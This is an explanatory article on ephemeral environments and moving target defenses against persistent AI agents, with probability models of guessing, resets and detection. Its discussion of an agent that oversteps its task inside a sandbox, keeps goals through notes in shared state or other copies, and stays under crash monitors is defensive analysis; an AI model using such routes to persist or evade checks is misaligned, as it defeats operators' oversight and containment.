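# Ephemeral environments and moving target defenses against persistent AI agents

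## What these defenses change and what an AI agent keeps

Moving target defenses repeatedly change some property of a system, such as its network addresses or memory layout, so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Ephemeral environments apply a related idea to a whole workspace. The defender runs a task in a container or virtual machine (a walled-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer), destroys that environment when the task ends or a set time has passed, and builds the next one from a clean image, a stored copy of the system in a known good state.

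Security engineers developed these defenses mainly against human intruders and the programs they write. AI agents are a newer kind of attacker. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can take many actions towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. It does not tire, its operator can start many copies of it, and it can often rewrite a lost program with little effort. How well the defenses work against an agent depends largely on what they take away from it.

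### Three measures and where they came from

A reset returns a system to a known clean state, removing whatever anyone has changed or planted since the last reset. Many public library computers reset when a user logs off, which discards downloads, altered settings and any malware. The time between two resets is the reset window.

Credential rotation replaces a password, key or token and makes the old one invalid. Hotels do this for every guest by keeping the lock on the door but changing which key card opens it.

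Randomization gives some property of the system a value that an attacker cannot know in advance. For example, phones and laptops load the parts of a program at random places in memory, a technique called address space layout randomization. Many attacks on faulty software make the program jump to a particular piece of code, which requires knowing where that code is. Re-randomization chooses a new random value while the system is in use.

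*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces moving target defense to several older lines of work. These include reconfigurable software and networks, research that borrowed the idea of diversity from biology, and fault-tolerant computing since the 1970s. Fault-tolerant computing includes N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that a single mistake does not bring down every copy. In 2009 a US federal research program, Networking and Information Technology Research and Development, explicitly promoted the concept, and a research community grew around it. The paper compares the defense to a shell game, in which the operator moves the cups until the player loses track of the pea. Its premise is that nobody can make a system perfectly secure, so the defender should keep it working during attacks and make those attacks more uncertain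 and require more resources. Strictly speaking, this differs from deception because moving a server makes the attacker's true information out of date rather than feeding the attacker false information, as a decoy server does.

The movement also has to be random. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* that an attacker with time to watch will eventually predict a fixed pattern and plan around it. For example, if a defender cycles through four configurations in the same order every day, an attacker can learn which one comes next and when.

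### The official vocabulary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers resets in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), its widely used catalog of security measures, or controls. Control SI-14, "Non-persistence", calls for components and services that start in a known state and shut down at the end of the session or at intervals the organization chooses. According to NIST, this spares the defender from first having to find out whether an intruder has got in, which is often difficult. NIST advises refreshing often enough to stop an attack from spreading or having its intended effect, but not so often that the system becomes unstable. An optional addition to the control has the organization get the fresh software from trusted sources, such as read-only media or secure offline storage.

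In SI-14, NIST makes the modest claim that non-persistence "increases the work factor" of adversaries, meaning the effort an attack takes, and tells organizations to assume that some percentage of attacks will succeed over a long period.

Randomization appears mainly in control SC-30, "Concealment and Misdirection". One of its additions, "Randomness", covers measures such as performing routine actions at different times of day and using different technologies or suppliers. Another calls for the organization to change where it processes or stores data, at a set frequency or at random intervals. NIST equates this addition with moving target defense, but researchers use the term more broadly, to include changes to memory layouts and software. The catalog puts address space layout randomization under a separate control on memory protection, SI-16. NIST's minor release of the catalog in August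 2025 lists no change to SI-14 or SC-30.

A companion volume from NIST, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, turns the controls into design techniques. It defines non-persistence as "Generate and retain resources as needed or for a limited time" and gives one-time passwords as an example, so the technique covers short-lived credentials as well as short-lived machines. It defines unpredictability as "Make changes randomly or unpredictably". In this scheme, a defender always combines unpredictability with another technique, for instance by moving a server at unpredictable times.

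### The stages of an intrusion

Sengupta and colleagues describe two common ways of dividing an attack into stages: a seven-step "cyber kill chain" from the defense company Lockheed Martin and a five-phase scheme for long campaigns. A simpler sequence is enough here. Suppose an attacker wants a company's customer database.

To find a target, the attacker first probes the network to learn which machines respond and what software they run. Suppose one is a web server running an old, flawed version of some program. The attacker prepares an input that exploits the flaw and sends it to the server, gaining a foothold, which is access inside the system. The foothold may carry few privileges, so the attacker next gains more by exploiting a second flaw or finding an administrator's password in a configuration file. With those privileges, the attacker moves to other machines, which security specialists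 call lateral movement, and eventually reaches the goal, which in this example is copying out the customer records. In long campaigns, the attacker then tries to keep this access in case there is more to take later.

Lateral movement repeats the earlier stages from the inside. The attacker has to find and break into each new machine, so a defense that invalidates reconnaissance or credentials can hinder the attacker more than once in the same attack. Much of the preparation, however, happens on the attacker's own computers, where the defender can't reset or rotate anything.

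### What each measure removes

By the middle of such an attack the intruder has collected several kinds of thing, and the three measures remove different ones.

| What the attacker holds | Reset | Credential rotation | Re-randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold on a machine | Removed, if it lies inside the reset area | Lost only if it depends on the old credential | Usually kept |
| Stolen credentials | Kept, and still valid | Made useless | Kept |
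| Knowledge of the layout | Kept, if the clean image has the same layout | Kept | Out of date for whatever changed |
| Tools (scripts, exploits) | Lost on the reset machine, kept elsewhere | Kept | Kept, though addresses written into them fail |
| Notes | Lost on the reset machine, kept elsewhere | Kept, unless they sit behind the old credential | Kept, partly out of date |
| General skill | Kept | Kept | Kept |
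| The goal | Kept by an attacker outside the reset area | Kept | Kept |

The "if" in the first row matters because a reset can miss some footholds. NIST lists places where an adversary can stay hidden for a long time, including firmware that runs before the operating system starts and the tools developers use to build software. Resetting the operating system does not change the firmware. If the attacker has corrupted the build tools, the defender may reinstall the foothold with every "clean" image. A more ordinary gap is shared state, which is any storage or service that survives a reset and that more than one run can read or write, such as a code repository or a package cache. An agent can leave notes there for the next run.

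Password rotation has a similar weak point. If the foothold survives and the new password goes into the same configuration file as the old one, the attacker can read the new one too. If the machine is reset but the password isn't rotated, the attacker still has a working password to the cleaned machine.

The row for general skill has no exceptions because none of these defenses changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that hold its skill. When an agent acts, the computer hosting the model uses the weights and the text of the session so far to produce the next step, which leaves the weights unchanged. That computer belongs to the model's provider or the attacker, and is normally separate from the target. A reset overwrites the target's disk and memory, a rotation changes which secrets the target accepts, and re-randomization changes addresses or layouts on the target.

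In the database example, a defender who applied all three measures would deprive the agent of its foothold, the administrator's password, the map of the network and any script left on the server. The agent could still scan a network, recognize an outdated program and write an exploit for it. If the clean image contains the same flawed program, the agent could get in the same way again after re-derivation, which means rebuilding a lost tool, exploit or plan from general skill instead of from saved files.

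Human attackers also keep their skill after a reset, but a person who loses a week's work may need days to redo it and may prefer an easier victim. An AI agent can run as many copies, and each new copy starts with the model's full skill.

A defender can sometimes cut an agent off from its weights. If the agent reaches its model through an account with a provider, the provider can cancel the account key. The model's skill remains intact, but the agent loses access to it unless the attacker finds another key or another model.

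Whether an agent keeps its goal after a reset is less clear than whether it keeps its skill. An agent that attacks from outside has its instructions on its operator's machine, where the defender's resets can't reach them. But an agent may also work inside the defender's own disposable environment, for example as a programming assistant that has begun to overstep its task. If the reset wipes the session as well as the workspace, that agent loses its plan along with its files. It can then regain the goal only from the same task instructions, notes in shared state, a message from another copy, or a tendency that training has left in the weights.

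### Two senses of "persistent"

Security writers use "persistent" to mean both keeping a foothold in a system and continuing to pursue a goal, and these defenses affect the two very differently. NIST's glossary entry for *advanced persistent threat*, the standard term for a skilled and well-funded intruder, covers both. Such an adversary typically aims at "establishing and extending footholds" in the target's systems, and it pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapting to the defenders' efforts to resist it.

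In the first sense, persistence means keeping access through something on the defender's machines, such as a hidden program or a spare account, which resets and rotations directly target. In the second sense, it means never giving up. This is a property of the attacker, so the defender can't remove it by wiping or replacing anything on the target. From here on, "persistent agent" is used in the second sense, for an agent that keeps pursuing a goal across failures and resets by retrying, storing information outside the reset area, or working through other copies, even if it has no access at a given moment. Agents that kept coming back after resets were the central problem in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

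For this kind of attacker, the useful measure is re-entry time, which is how long the attacker needs to regain the same access after a reset removes them. With daily resets, an attacker who needs a month to re-enter seldom has a foothold, while one who needs ten minutes loses only about ten minutes of access a day.

### Slowing and containing

A defense can make an attacker work harder without containing the attacker. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* separately defines the effects a defense can have on an attacker, and five of them are relevant to resets and moving targets.

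| Effect | What the defense does | What then happens to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Increases the time an attack needs | Succeeds, but later than intended |
| Exert | Increases the effort or resources needed | Gives up, spends more, or reveals methods held in reserve |
| Expunge | Removes corrupted or suspect resources | Loses a capability for some period |
| Shorten | Limits how long the harm lasts | Affects the defender's resources for less time |
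| Contain | Restricts the effects to a limited set of resources | Reaches fewer resources than planned |

To illustrate "expunge", NIST describes a defender who refreshes critical software from a good copy at random intervals, which deletes the malware inside. This is a reset, and it limits how long malware can persist. To illustrate "contain", NIST describes internal firewalls and separated networks that limit how far malware can spread by confining it to the part already infected. NIST adds that no effect is ever complete, whatever its name suggests, and that its analysis cannot determine how strongly any of them would affect a given attacker.

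Delay can become prevention in some cases. If an attack needs six uninterrupted hours, the system resets every hour, and no progress carries over, the attack fails every time. The last condition is hard to meet, as the table of what an attacker keeps shows. "Exert" also depends on an unstated condition, because the attacker gives up only when the extra effort or expense matters to whoever bears it. An agent that does not tire and runs in many copies may well continue anyway.

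Slowing and containment need different measurements. To show slowing, an experimenter compares the time, attempts or money that the same attacker needs to reach the same goal with and without the defense. To show containment, the experimenter has to keep raising the attacker's budget and record everything the attacker reaches, because a trial that stops after an hour with no break-in is consistent with either effect. As the budget grows, the success rate keeps rising if the defense only slows the attacker, but levels off if the defense contains it, and the resources beyond the boundary stay untouched.

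If a hundred independent runs produce no escapes, the escape rate could still be as high as about 3% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who starts a thousand runs at that rate should expect about thirty escapes.

Research on moving target defenses has often measured only the first kind of effect. Cho and colleagues describe a survey by Farris and Cybenko, who approached 120 cyber-defense experts and evaluated 39 techniques. Randomizing memory layouts or machine instructions had the best balance of cost and effectiveness, and randomizing networks had the worst. But the survey defined effectiveness as the attacker's workload, so the ranking compares how much the techniques slow an attacker and does not show whether any of them contains one.

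## The arithmetic of guessing against a changing target

If an attacker can only guess, re-randomizing the hidden value at most doubles the average number of guesses needed, however often the defender does it. Re-randomization helps far more when the attacker can work out the value piece by piece, because each change erases the attacker's progress.

### One hidden value

Suppose a defender picks one of N equally likely values, such as the memory address of a piece of code, and the attacker has to guess it exactly. A wrong guess reveals only that the guess was wrong.

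If the value stays fixed, the attacker tries each of the N possibilities at most once. The right one is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so the attacker needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average, which is the mean of the numbers from 1 to N. If the defender redraws the value at random after every try, ruling out wrong guesses doesn't help, because a value that was wrong a moment ago may now be right. Each try succeeds with probability 1/N, so the attacker needs N tries on average, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six. Redrawing therefore multiplies the average number of tries by 2N/(N + 1), which is always less than 2.

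Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, derived this result for a Linux system that loaded shared code at one of 65,536 positions. The Apache web server handles requests through child processes that inherit their parent's memory layout, so the layout stays the same after a wrong guess crashes a child. A single-process server must restart after a crash and gets a new layout each time. The attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average against Apache and 65,536 against the single-process server. At 100 guesses a second, that takes about 5.5 minutes and 10.9 minutes respectively. The defender would gain as much by doubling the number of positions once, without moving anything afterward.

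The defender can get most of this benefit without changing the value often. If the value changes after every m tries, the attacker needs N − (m − 1)/2 tries on average. At this rate, a change every ten seconds is a change every 1,000 tries, and the attacker needs an average of about 65,037 tries. Changing the value after every try would make the average attack only five seconds longer than this.

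An attacker searching for a fixed value among N possibilities is certain to find it within N tries. If the value changes after every try, the chance of missing N times in a row is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, so an attacker with a deadline may fail. But constant change only delays an attacker that can keep trying, because the chance of still having missed falls below 1% after 5N tries, which take 55 minutes in this example.

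### When partial knowledge builds up

A secret four bytes long has about 4.3 billion possible values, since each byte can take 256. If the attacker has to guess all four bytes at once, the factor of two applies as before. But if the attacker can confirm each byte before guessing the next, each byte takes 128.5 tries on average, so the whole secret takes 514. At 100 tries a second, that is about five seconds.

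If the defender picks a new random secret after each failed guess, the attacker must get four bytes right in a row. This takes about 4.3 billion tries on average, or 16 months at the same rate, which is about eight million times as long as the attack takes against a fixed secret.

Re-randomization is worthwhile when an attack accumulates partial knowledge, because a redraw destroys that knowledge. An attacker searching byte by byte loses correct bytes, each of which had cut the remaining possibilities by a factor of 256. In a blind search, the attacker loses only a list of wrong answers, each of which had ruled out just one possibility in N.

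*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) analyzes this kind of attack on instruction set randomization, which scrambles a program's machine instructions with a secret key so that any code an attacker injects turns into nonsense. The attacker can guess the scrambled form of a very short instruction and watch how the server reacts. With most flaws, a correct one-byte guess looks the same from outside as a wrong one, so the attacker has to use a two-byte instruction that sends the server into an endless loop. If the four-byte key is fixed, finding it then takes about 65,500 tries, still far fewer than the 4.3 billion possible keys.

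A defender often can't tell which requests are guesses, so in the model the key changes after a set number of tries. The averages below assume a four-byte key that the attacker can test one byte at a time, at 100 tries a second.

| Key changes after | Chance of success before each change | Average tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | (no change) | 514 | 5 seconds |
| 100 tries | 1 in 1,100 | 110,000 | 18 minutes |
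| 50 tries | 1 in 19,000 | 930,000 | 2.6 hours |
| 25 tries | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million | 24 hours |
| 4 tries | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion | 5.4 years |

Unlike in the blind search, the speed of change matters a great deal here. Evans and colleagues call the defense ineffective when the key changes only every 50 or 100 tries, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. They thought changing it every 4 or 25 network messages would probably add too much overhead, but they also cite an experiment in which replacing such keys every 100 milliseconds slowed the program by 14% on average.

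### Five classes of attack

The same chapter divides attacks on randomized systems into five classes. It assumes throughout that the attacker knows of a flaw that the defender does not.

| Class | What the attacker does | What re-randomization adds |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a flaw that does not depend on the randomized property | Nothing |
| Deputy | Tricks the program into applying its own secret transformation to the attacker's input | Nothing |
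| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses, sometimes after making many values work equally well | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Gets the program to leak the secret, then uses it | May stop the attack if changes are very frequent |
| Incremental | Learns the secret in pieces over many probes | Possibly a large advantage |

SQL injection is an example of circumvention. The attacker enters database commands into an input such as a web form, and the attack works no matter where the server's code is in memory.

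Entropy reduction lowers the effective N. For instance, an attacker who can place code in the target's memory may put 127 do-nothing instructions in front of the attack code. A jump to any of them leads to the attack code, so one guess covers about 128 addresses. In some browser attacks, the attacker fills so much memory with copies of the code that the first guess usually works.

To stop a probing attack, the defender has to change the secret after it leaks and before the attacker uses it. This window is short because a program can automatically build the exploit from the leaked information. Evans and colleagues estimate the window at about two network round trips, and consider the overhead of such frequent changes too high for most services. Less frequent changes still have some value, because each one makes a leaked layout useless and forces the attacker to obtain another leak.

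### Many vulnerable machines in one network

An attacker scanning a network usually has more than one acceptable target. In *Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (2014), Carroll, Crouse and colleagues modeled a defense that periodically gives machines new network addresses. Their probability models relate the attacker's success to the size of the network, the number of addresses scanned, the number of vulnerable systems and the frequency of shuffling. They found shuffling acceptable when a small number of vulnerable systems sit in a large address space, though it burdens legitimate users. Simulations and recorded network traffic supported this result.

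The arithmetic of sampling helps explain the condition about vulnerable systems. Suppose v of the N addresses belong to vulnerable machines. Scanning a static network is like drawing cards without putting them back. *FRVM* (Sharma, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes a network that keeps changing its visible addresses, and uses the corresponding formula, the hypergeometric distribution, for the static case. On average, the attacker finds a first vulnerable machine after (N + 1)/(v + 1) scans. If the defender reshuffles the addresses after every scan, which is like returning each card to the deck, the average becomes N/v.

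In a large network, shuffling therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about 1 + 1/v. This doubles the work if there is one vulnerable machine, but adds only 10% if there are ten and 1% if there are a hundred. Suppose a network has 65,536 addresses, a hundred of which belong to vulnerable machines, and an attacker scans 1,000 of the addresses. The chance of finding at least one vulnerable machine is 78.5% if the network is static and 78.3% if it shuffles constantly. Patching 99 of the hundred vulnerable machines would cut the chance to 1.5%.

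These figures cover only the search. Shuffling hurts an attacker more when they scan first to build a list of targets and attack later, because the list goes out of date when the addresses change.

### What an automated attacker changes

The average time a guessing attack takes is the average number of tries divided by the number of searchers and by each searcher's rate of tries. Automation can raise both the number of searchers and their rate, but it does not change N, the number of values the defender draws from.

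Almohri, Watson and Evans (2019) point out in *Predictability of IP Address Allocations for Cloud Computing Platforms* that parallel attackers who divide up an address space shorten the search in proportion to their number, as long as the server can respond fast enough, though the total resources needed stay the same. In the example with 65,536 positions, a hundred copies making 100 tries a second each would cut the average from 10.9 minutes to under seven seconds, even with a change after every try. The copies would not need to coordinate, because the constant changes make each guess independent of the others. If the value were fixed, they would have to divide up the possibilities to avoid repeating one another's guesses.

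The attacker's speed has a much larger effect on the byte-by-byte attack if the defender changes the key at fixed time intervals. If the key changes every 100 milliseconds, an attacker making 100 tries a second gets ten tries per interval and needs about 24 days on average. At 1,000 tries a second, the attacker gets a hundred tries per interval and needs less than two minutes. Being ten times faster shortens the attack by a factor of roughly 19,000 because more of the work fits between two changes, so a schedule that holds off one attacker may be nearly useless against a somewhat faster one.

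A short script can do all of this guessing without an AI agent. An agent is more likely to gain an advantage by changing the kind of attack, for example by noticing an error message that leaks an address and giving up the blind search.

An attacker may also discover that N is smaller than the defender believes. Almohri and colleagues tested this by repeatedly requesting and releasing addresses as ordinary customers of Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud Platform. They received only 2,143 different addresses from 30,187 allocations in Amazon's São Paulo region, and only 42 from 29,025 allocations on Google's platform. A defender who relied on these providers for fresh addresses would have been hiding among far fewer than the roughly four billion addresses that IPv4 allows. The providers may have changed their methods since, but a defender can repeat the measurement before relying on them.

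### A larger N or fewer tries

Doubling the number of possible positions, N, doubles the attacker's work. Re-randomization can at most double the work of blind guessing, however often the target moves, but each further doubling of N doubles it again. Shacham and colleagues therefore recommended moving from 32-bit to 64-bit computers, which they expected to offer at least 40 bits of randomness, or about 1.1 trillion positions. At 100 tries a second, finding a fixed value would then take about 174 years on average. A thousand parallel searchers could in principle cut that to about two months, but they would have to send one server 100,000 faulty requests a second, which its owner would be unlikely to miss.

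Network addresses offer even more room. Rizvi and Heidemann (2021), in *Chhoyhopper*, describe a server that moves every minute among 2^64 addresses of the newer IPv6 format. They estimate that a scanner checking 200 million addresses a second would take about 3,000 years to find it. At that speed, the same scanner could check all 65,536 port numbers (the numbered channels on a single address) in a third of a millisecond. Nearly all of the protection against scanning comes from the size of the space, since a server that never moved would still take about 1,500 years to find. Moving mainly helps against someone who sees the address in network traffic, because that address stops accepting new connections within two minutes. Every legitimate client needs a secret key, shared in advance, to calculate where the server is, so the method can't be used for a public website.

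A defender can also enlarge N by combining defenses. Evans and colleagues give the example of a memory address with 24 bits of randomness and an instruction key that the attacker could otherwise guess one byte at a time. If a wrong guess at either crashes the server, the attacker has to get both right at once and faces 2^24 × 2^8 possibilities, or about 4.3 billion. If the attacker can test them separately, there are only 2^24 + 2^8 possibilities, or under 17 million.

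Limiting the number of tries, by contrast, takes away the benefit of speed. An attacker who gets k tries at a fixed value succeeds with probability k/N, however fast the tries are. Ten tries at 65,536 positions succeed about 0.015% of the time. The limit must apply to the total number of tries, because an attacker can stay under a rate limit. Shacham and colleagues describe a monitor that reacts to ten crashes within a minute, which an attacker can evade by making nine attempts a minute. The search then takes about two and a half days on average, or five if the layout changes after every crash, and an agent that does not tire can wait that long.

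Per-source limits have a similar weakness, because an attacker who controls many machines can make each guess from a different one. The defender could instead shut down the server after a few crashes from any source, but then anyone able to crash it could keep it offline. Shacham and colleagues cite reports from 2000 that an hour of downtime cost Amazon about $180,000. They conclude that no reasonable crash monitor can stop the guessing without making such outages easier to cause.

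Even with a strict limit on total tries per target, the number of possible layouts, N, must be large when there are many targets. If an attacker can make ten tries at each of 1,000 servers, each with 65,536 possible layouts, the chance of breaking into at least one is about 14%. With 40 bits of randomness, it is about one in 110 million.

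## Models of timed resets against repeated attacks

Scheduled resets delay an attack only if it needs several steps and the reset erases the steps already completed. An attacker who can finish well within one reset window loses very little. Even then, resets force the attacker to break in repeatedly, which gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. The mathematical models below quantify these effects, and their results depend heavily on how fast attackers work and how few resources they need.

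### FlipIt: two players and one resource

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a single resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can move at any time. Each move has a fixed cost and immediately gives the player control until the other player moves. The defender might move by resetting a password or rebuilding a virtual machine.

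Neither player sees the other's moves. A player finds out who held the resource only by moving, so the defender may spend a move cleaning a machine that nobody had broken into. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving. Costs are in units of time, so a move that costs two hours raises a player's score only if it brings more than two hours of control.

Suppose a defender and an attacker each act at regular intervals without knowing the other's timing. If the defender resets a server daily and the attacker breaks in weekly, the attacker controls the server for half a day each week on average, or about 7% of the time. An attacker who breaks in every hour controls it about 98% of the time.

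If each player chooses the best pace given the other's, the player with the more expensive move scores zero. For example, if a break-in costs a tenth as much as a reset, the defender controls the resource only 5% of the time and spends as much on resets as that control is worth.

A defender whose resets cost little enough can make attacking unprofitable by resetting often. An attacker who can't tell when resets happen arrives halfway through a reset window on average, so each break-in brings, on average, at most half a window of control. If the cost of a break-in is measured in time in control, attacking is unprofitable when the window is shorter than twice that cost. An attacker who knows the timing can strike right after each reset and keep nearly the whole window, so the window has to be shorter than the cost of one break-in. If a break-in costs the equivalent of two hours of control,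 the defender must reset more often than every four hours against the uninformed attacker and every two hours against the informed one. For an agent whose break-ins cost the equivalent of one minute, these limits shrink to two minutes and one minute.

Attackers can often learn when resets happen, for example by trying to log in with a stolen password to see whether it still works. Van Dijk and colleagues found that evenly spaced resets do badly against such an attacker unless they are frequent enough to make attacking unprofitable. A better schedule makes a reset equally likely in every minute, regardless of when the last one happened, so knowing that time doesn't help the attacker. In simulations, adding a fixed minimum wait before each random interval raised the defender's score by a further 15% to 140%.

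A player can also learn its opponent's schedule during the game. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) built a reinforcement learning player that starts with no knowledge of its opponent's strategy. Against an opponent who moves at regular intervals, it learned to move immediately after each of the opponent's moves.

FlipIt's score is a suitable measure when an attacker wants lasting control, for instance to keep reading a company's email. It understates the harm when an attacker needs to copy a database only once, since a few minutes of control may be enough.

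### PLADD: an attacker who learns

In FlipIt, every break-in succeeds immediately, and experience makes no difference. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) changes both assumptions. In PLADD (Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender), each attack takes a random length of time, and attacks after the first success are faster on average. The attacker pays a fixed amount to start an attack, and more the longer it runs.

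The defender has two moves. A "take" regains control of the resource but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact and does not interrupt an attack under way. A "morph" regains control, cancels any attack under way and returns the attacker to the slower speed of a beginner. *Moving Target Defense for Service-oriented Mission-critical Networks* (Ergenç, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both: a take could reset one service, and a morph could move several services to other machines with different configurations.

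Jones and colleagues worked out the best way to make attacking unprofitable in two cases, which differ in how long a beginner needs to break in. In both, a take uses 1 unit of the defender's time, a morph uses 3, and an experienced attacker needs 10 units on average to break in. The table also gives the score of the less effective move in each case, calculated from the same equations.

| Average time a beginner needs | Defender's score with takes only | Defender's score with morphs only |
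|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 20 units | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Morphing works better than taking when experience makes the attacker ten times faster, because the defender can then wait almost 43 time units between morphs. When experience only doubles the attacker's speed, the defender would have to morph about every 11 units, and does better with a take, which uses fewer resources, every 5.5 units. In their search, Jones and colleagues found no case in which mixing the two moves worked better than using only one.

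A take is more useful than a morph against an AI agent that can work out a new configuration in minutes. Such an agent is almost as fast after a morph as before it, so the defender uses more resources for little more than an ordinary reset. The exception is an attack with a long series of stages, where a morph may be valuable because it cancels the work in progress.

Jones and colleagues proved that a defender in PLADD can always move often enough to make attacking unprofitable, but doing so may cost more than the system is worth. Take the case where the defender makes a take every 5.5 time units, and suppose the attacker becomes ten times faster and can start each attack at a tenth of the cost. The defender then has to make a take every 0.55 time units. Each take still costs 1 unit, so the defender spends almost twice what full-time control would be worth. Jones and colleagues also found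 that morphing is worthwhile in fewer situations as attacks get cheaper. They did not fit their costs to real systems, so a company can't use these numbers to decide how often to reset.

### When every change costs something

Other models describe the work of changing a system in more detail. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) models a defender who chooses one of several configurations in each round. For example, a web application with two interchangeable databases and versions in two programming languages has up to four configurations. The switching cost depends on the old and new configurations, since replacing both the database and the language takes more work than replacing one. Every configuration has some vulnerability, and the attacker can base each attack on the configurations used so far.

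The defender does not know in advance which attacks will come and has to learn from the results. Researchers often judge a learning method by its regret, which is how much worse it does in total than the best single choice would have done. If switching is free, some methods make the average regret per round approach zero. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee this when there are switching costs and the attacker adapts. In the worst case, a defender who keeps moving does worse per round, on average, than one who had picked the best configuration and stayed with it. In tests with data from a public vulnerability database, however, their own methods matched the best existing ones while using less information about the attacker.

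Ergenç and colleagues instead give the defender a fixed number of moves and calculate when to make them. The defender doesn't know which of several attacks is coming, so one schedule has to work against all of them, and a schedule that completely blocks one attack may leave gaps for another. Their schedules kept the system under the defender's control for up to 90% of its operating time. But the model requires estimates of how long each attack takes and assumes that the attacker does not learn. An agent that attacks much faster than the defender expected could control the system for much longer.

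### A three-stage attack

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose first that an attack consists of a single step that has the same chance of success every minute and takes three hours on average. Jones and colleagues use this pattern to represent an attacker who makes one independent attempt after another. Resets do not delay the first success, because the attacker has no partial progress to lose.

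Suppose the attack has three stages, such as gaining a foothold, obtaining an administrator's password and reaching the database. Each stage has a constant chance of success per minute and takes an hour on average, so the whole attack takes an average of three hours without resets. If a reset wipes out all completed stages, the attacker has to finish all three within one window. The chance of this is 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), where x is the length of the window divided by the average length of a stage.

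With hourly resets, x is 1 and the attack has an 8% chance of succeeding in each window. It takes about 12 hours on average, four times as long as before. An agent that works ten times faster needs six minutes per stage, so x is 10. It succeeds in 99.7% of windows, and hourly resets delay it by about two seconds on average.

The table gives the average time to the first success, assuming that resets are instantaneous and the attacker starts again immediately.

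| Attacker | No resets | Hourly resets | Resets every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, three hours on average | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Three stages of one hour each | 3 hours | 12 hours | 4.8 days |
| Three stages of six minutes each | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 27 minutes |
| A hundred independent copies of the one-hour-per-stage attacker | 23 minutes | 23 minutes | 73 minutes |

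A hundred slow copies have a 99.98% chance of at least one success in the first hourly window, assuming that the copies succeed or fail independently. If they all try the same exploit and it doesn't work on this server, a hundred copies are no more likely to succeed than one.

The example also assumes that a reset destroys everything the attacker has achieved. An agent that completes one stage on its own computer, such as writing an exploit, keeps the result after a reset. It then has to fit only two stages into an hour, which raises the slow attacker's chance of success per window from 8% to 26%. If the agent can save its progress after every stage, resets no longer delay it.

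Even where resets work well, they slow this attacker but don't contain it. The slow attacker fails in 92% of hourly windows but has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once within two days.

### How long the attacker keeps control

An attacker who has broken in once may be able to return much faster. If re-entry always takes the same time, and that time is shorter than the reset window, the attacker holds the system for this share of the time:

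share held = 1 − (re-entry time ÷ reset window)

If an attacker needs ten minutes to re-enter after each reset, it controls the system 99% of the time under daily resets, 83% under hourly resets and 33% under resets every 15 minutes. If it needs only one minute, it controls the system 93% of the time even with resets every 15 minutes. To limit the attacker's control to 10% of the time, the defender would have to reset about every 11 minutes if re-entry takes ten minutes, and about every 67 seconds if it takes one.

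According to this formula, a reset every five minutes would shut out an attacker who always needs ten minutes to get back in. But re-entry times usually vary. If they average ten minutes and follow the constant-chance pattern, the attacker holds the system 48% of the time with resets every 15 minutes, according to PLADD's equations, compared with 33% when re-entry always takes ten minutes. With resets every five minutes, the attacker still holds the system 21% of the time, because some attempts succeed quickly.

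The benefit of a smaller share depends on what the attacker wants. Every reset takes computing time from an attacker who runs their own programs on a stolen server, but an attacker copying a file that takes two minutes to transfer needs only one successful visit.

### More chances to notice the attack

Resets can still help when re-entry is fast, because an attacker who wants to stay has to break in again after each one. Each re-entry may leave traces such as failed logins, unusual network traffic or a crashed program. If the defender independently notices each re-entry with probability q, the attacker stays unseen through n re-entries with probability (1 − q)^n.

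If each re-entry carries a 5% chance of detection, an agent that must return 24 times in a day of hourly resets has a 29% chance of staying undetected. Resetting every 15 minutes would require 96 re-entries a day and lower that chance to 0.7%. If the chance of detection per re-entry is 1%, the agent has a 79% chance of staying undetected through a day of hourly resets.

Running many copies also increases the risk of detection. If each of the hundred slow copies has a 5% chance of attracting attention, the probability that all go unnoticed is 0.6%. But the first copy succeeds after 23 minutes on average, so an analyst who reads the alert the next morning is too late to prevent the break-in.

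The independence assumption may be too favorable to the defender. If an agent returns the same way each time, a monitor that misses it once may miss it every time. The defender also has to act on a detection, for instance by fixing the flaw. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend close monitoring because, in their game, any information about the opponent's moves helps a player time its own moves better.

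### Proactive recovery across several machines

FlipIt and PLADD model a single resource, but real systems usually have several that an attacker can target, as *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) points out. Spreading a service over several machines can guarantee that the service keeps working correctly while an attacker controls some of them, provided the defender cleans machines fast enough.

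Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, modeled an attacker who moves through a network like a virus. The attacker may eventually infect every machine, but no more than a fixed fraction of them in any one round. They showed how the network can still compute correct results by using extra machines and computation. The model assumes that the defender can detect infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones.

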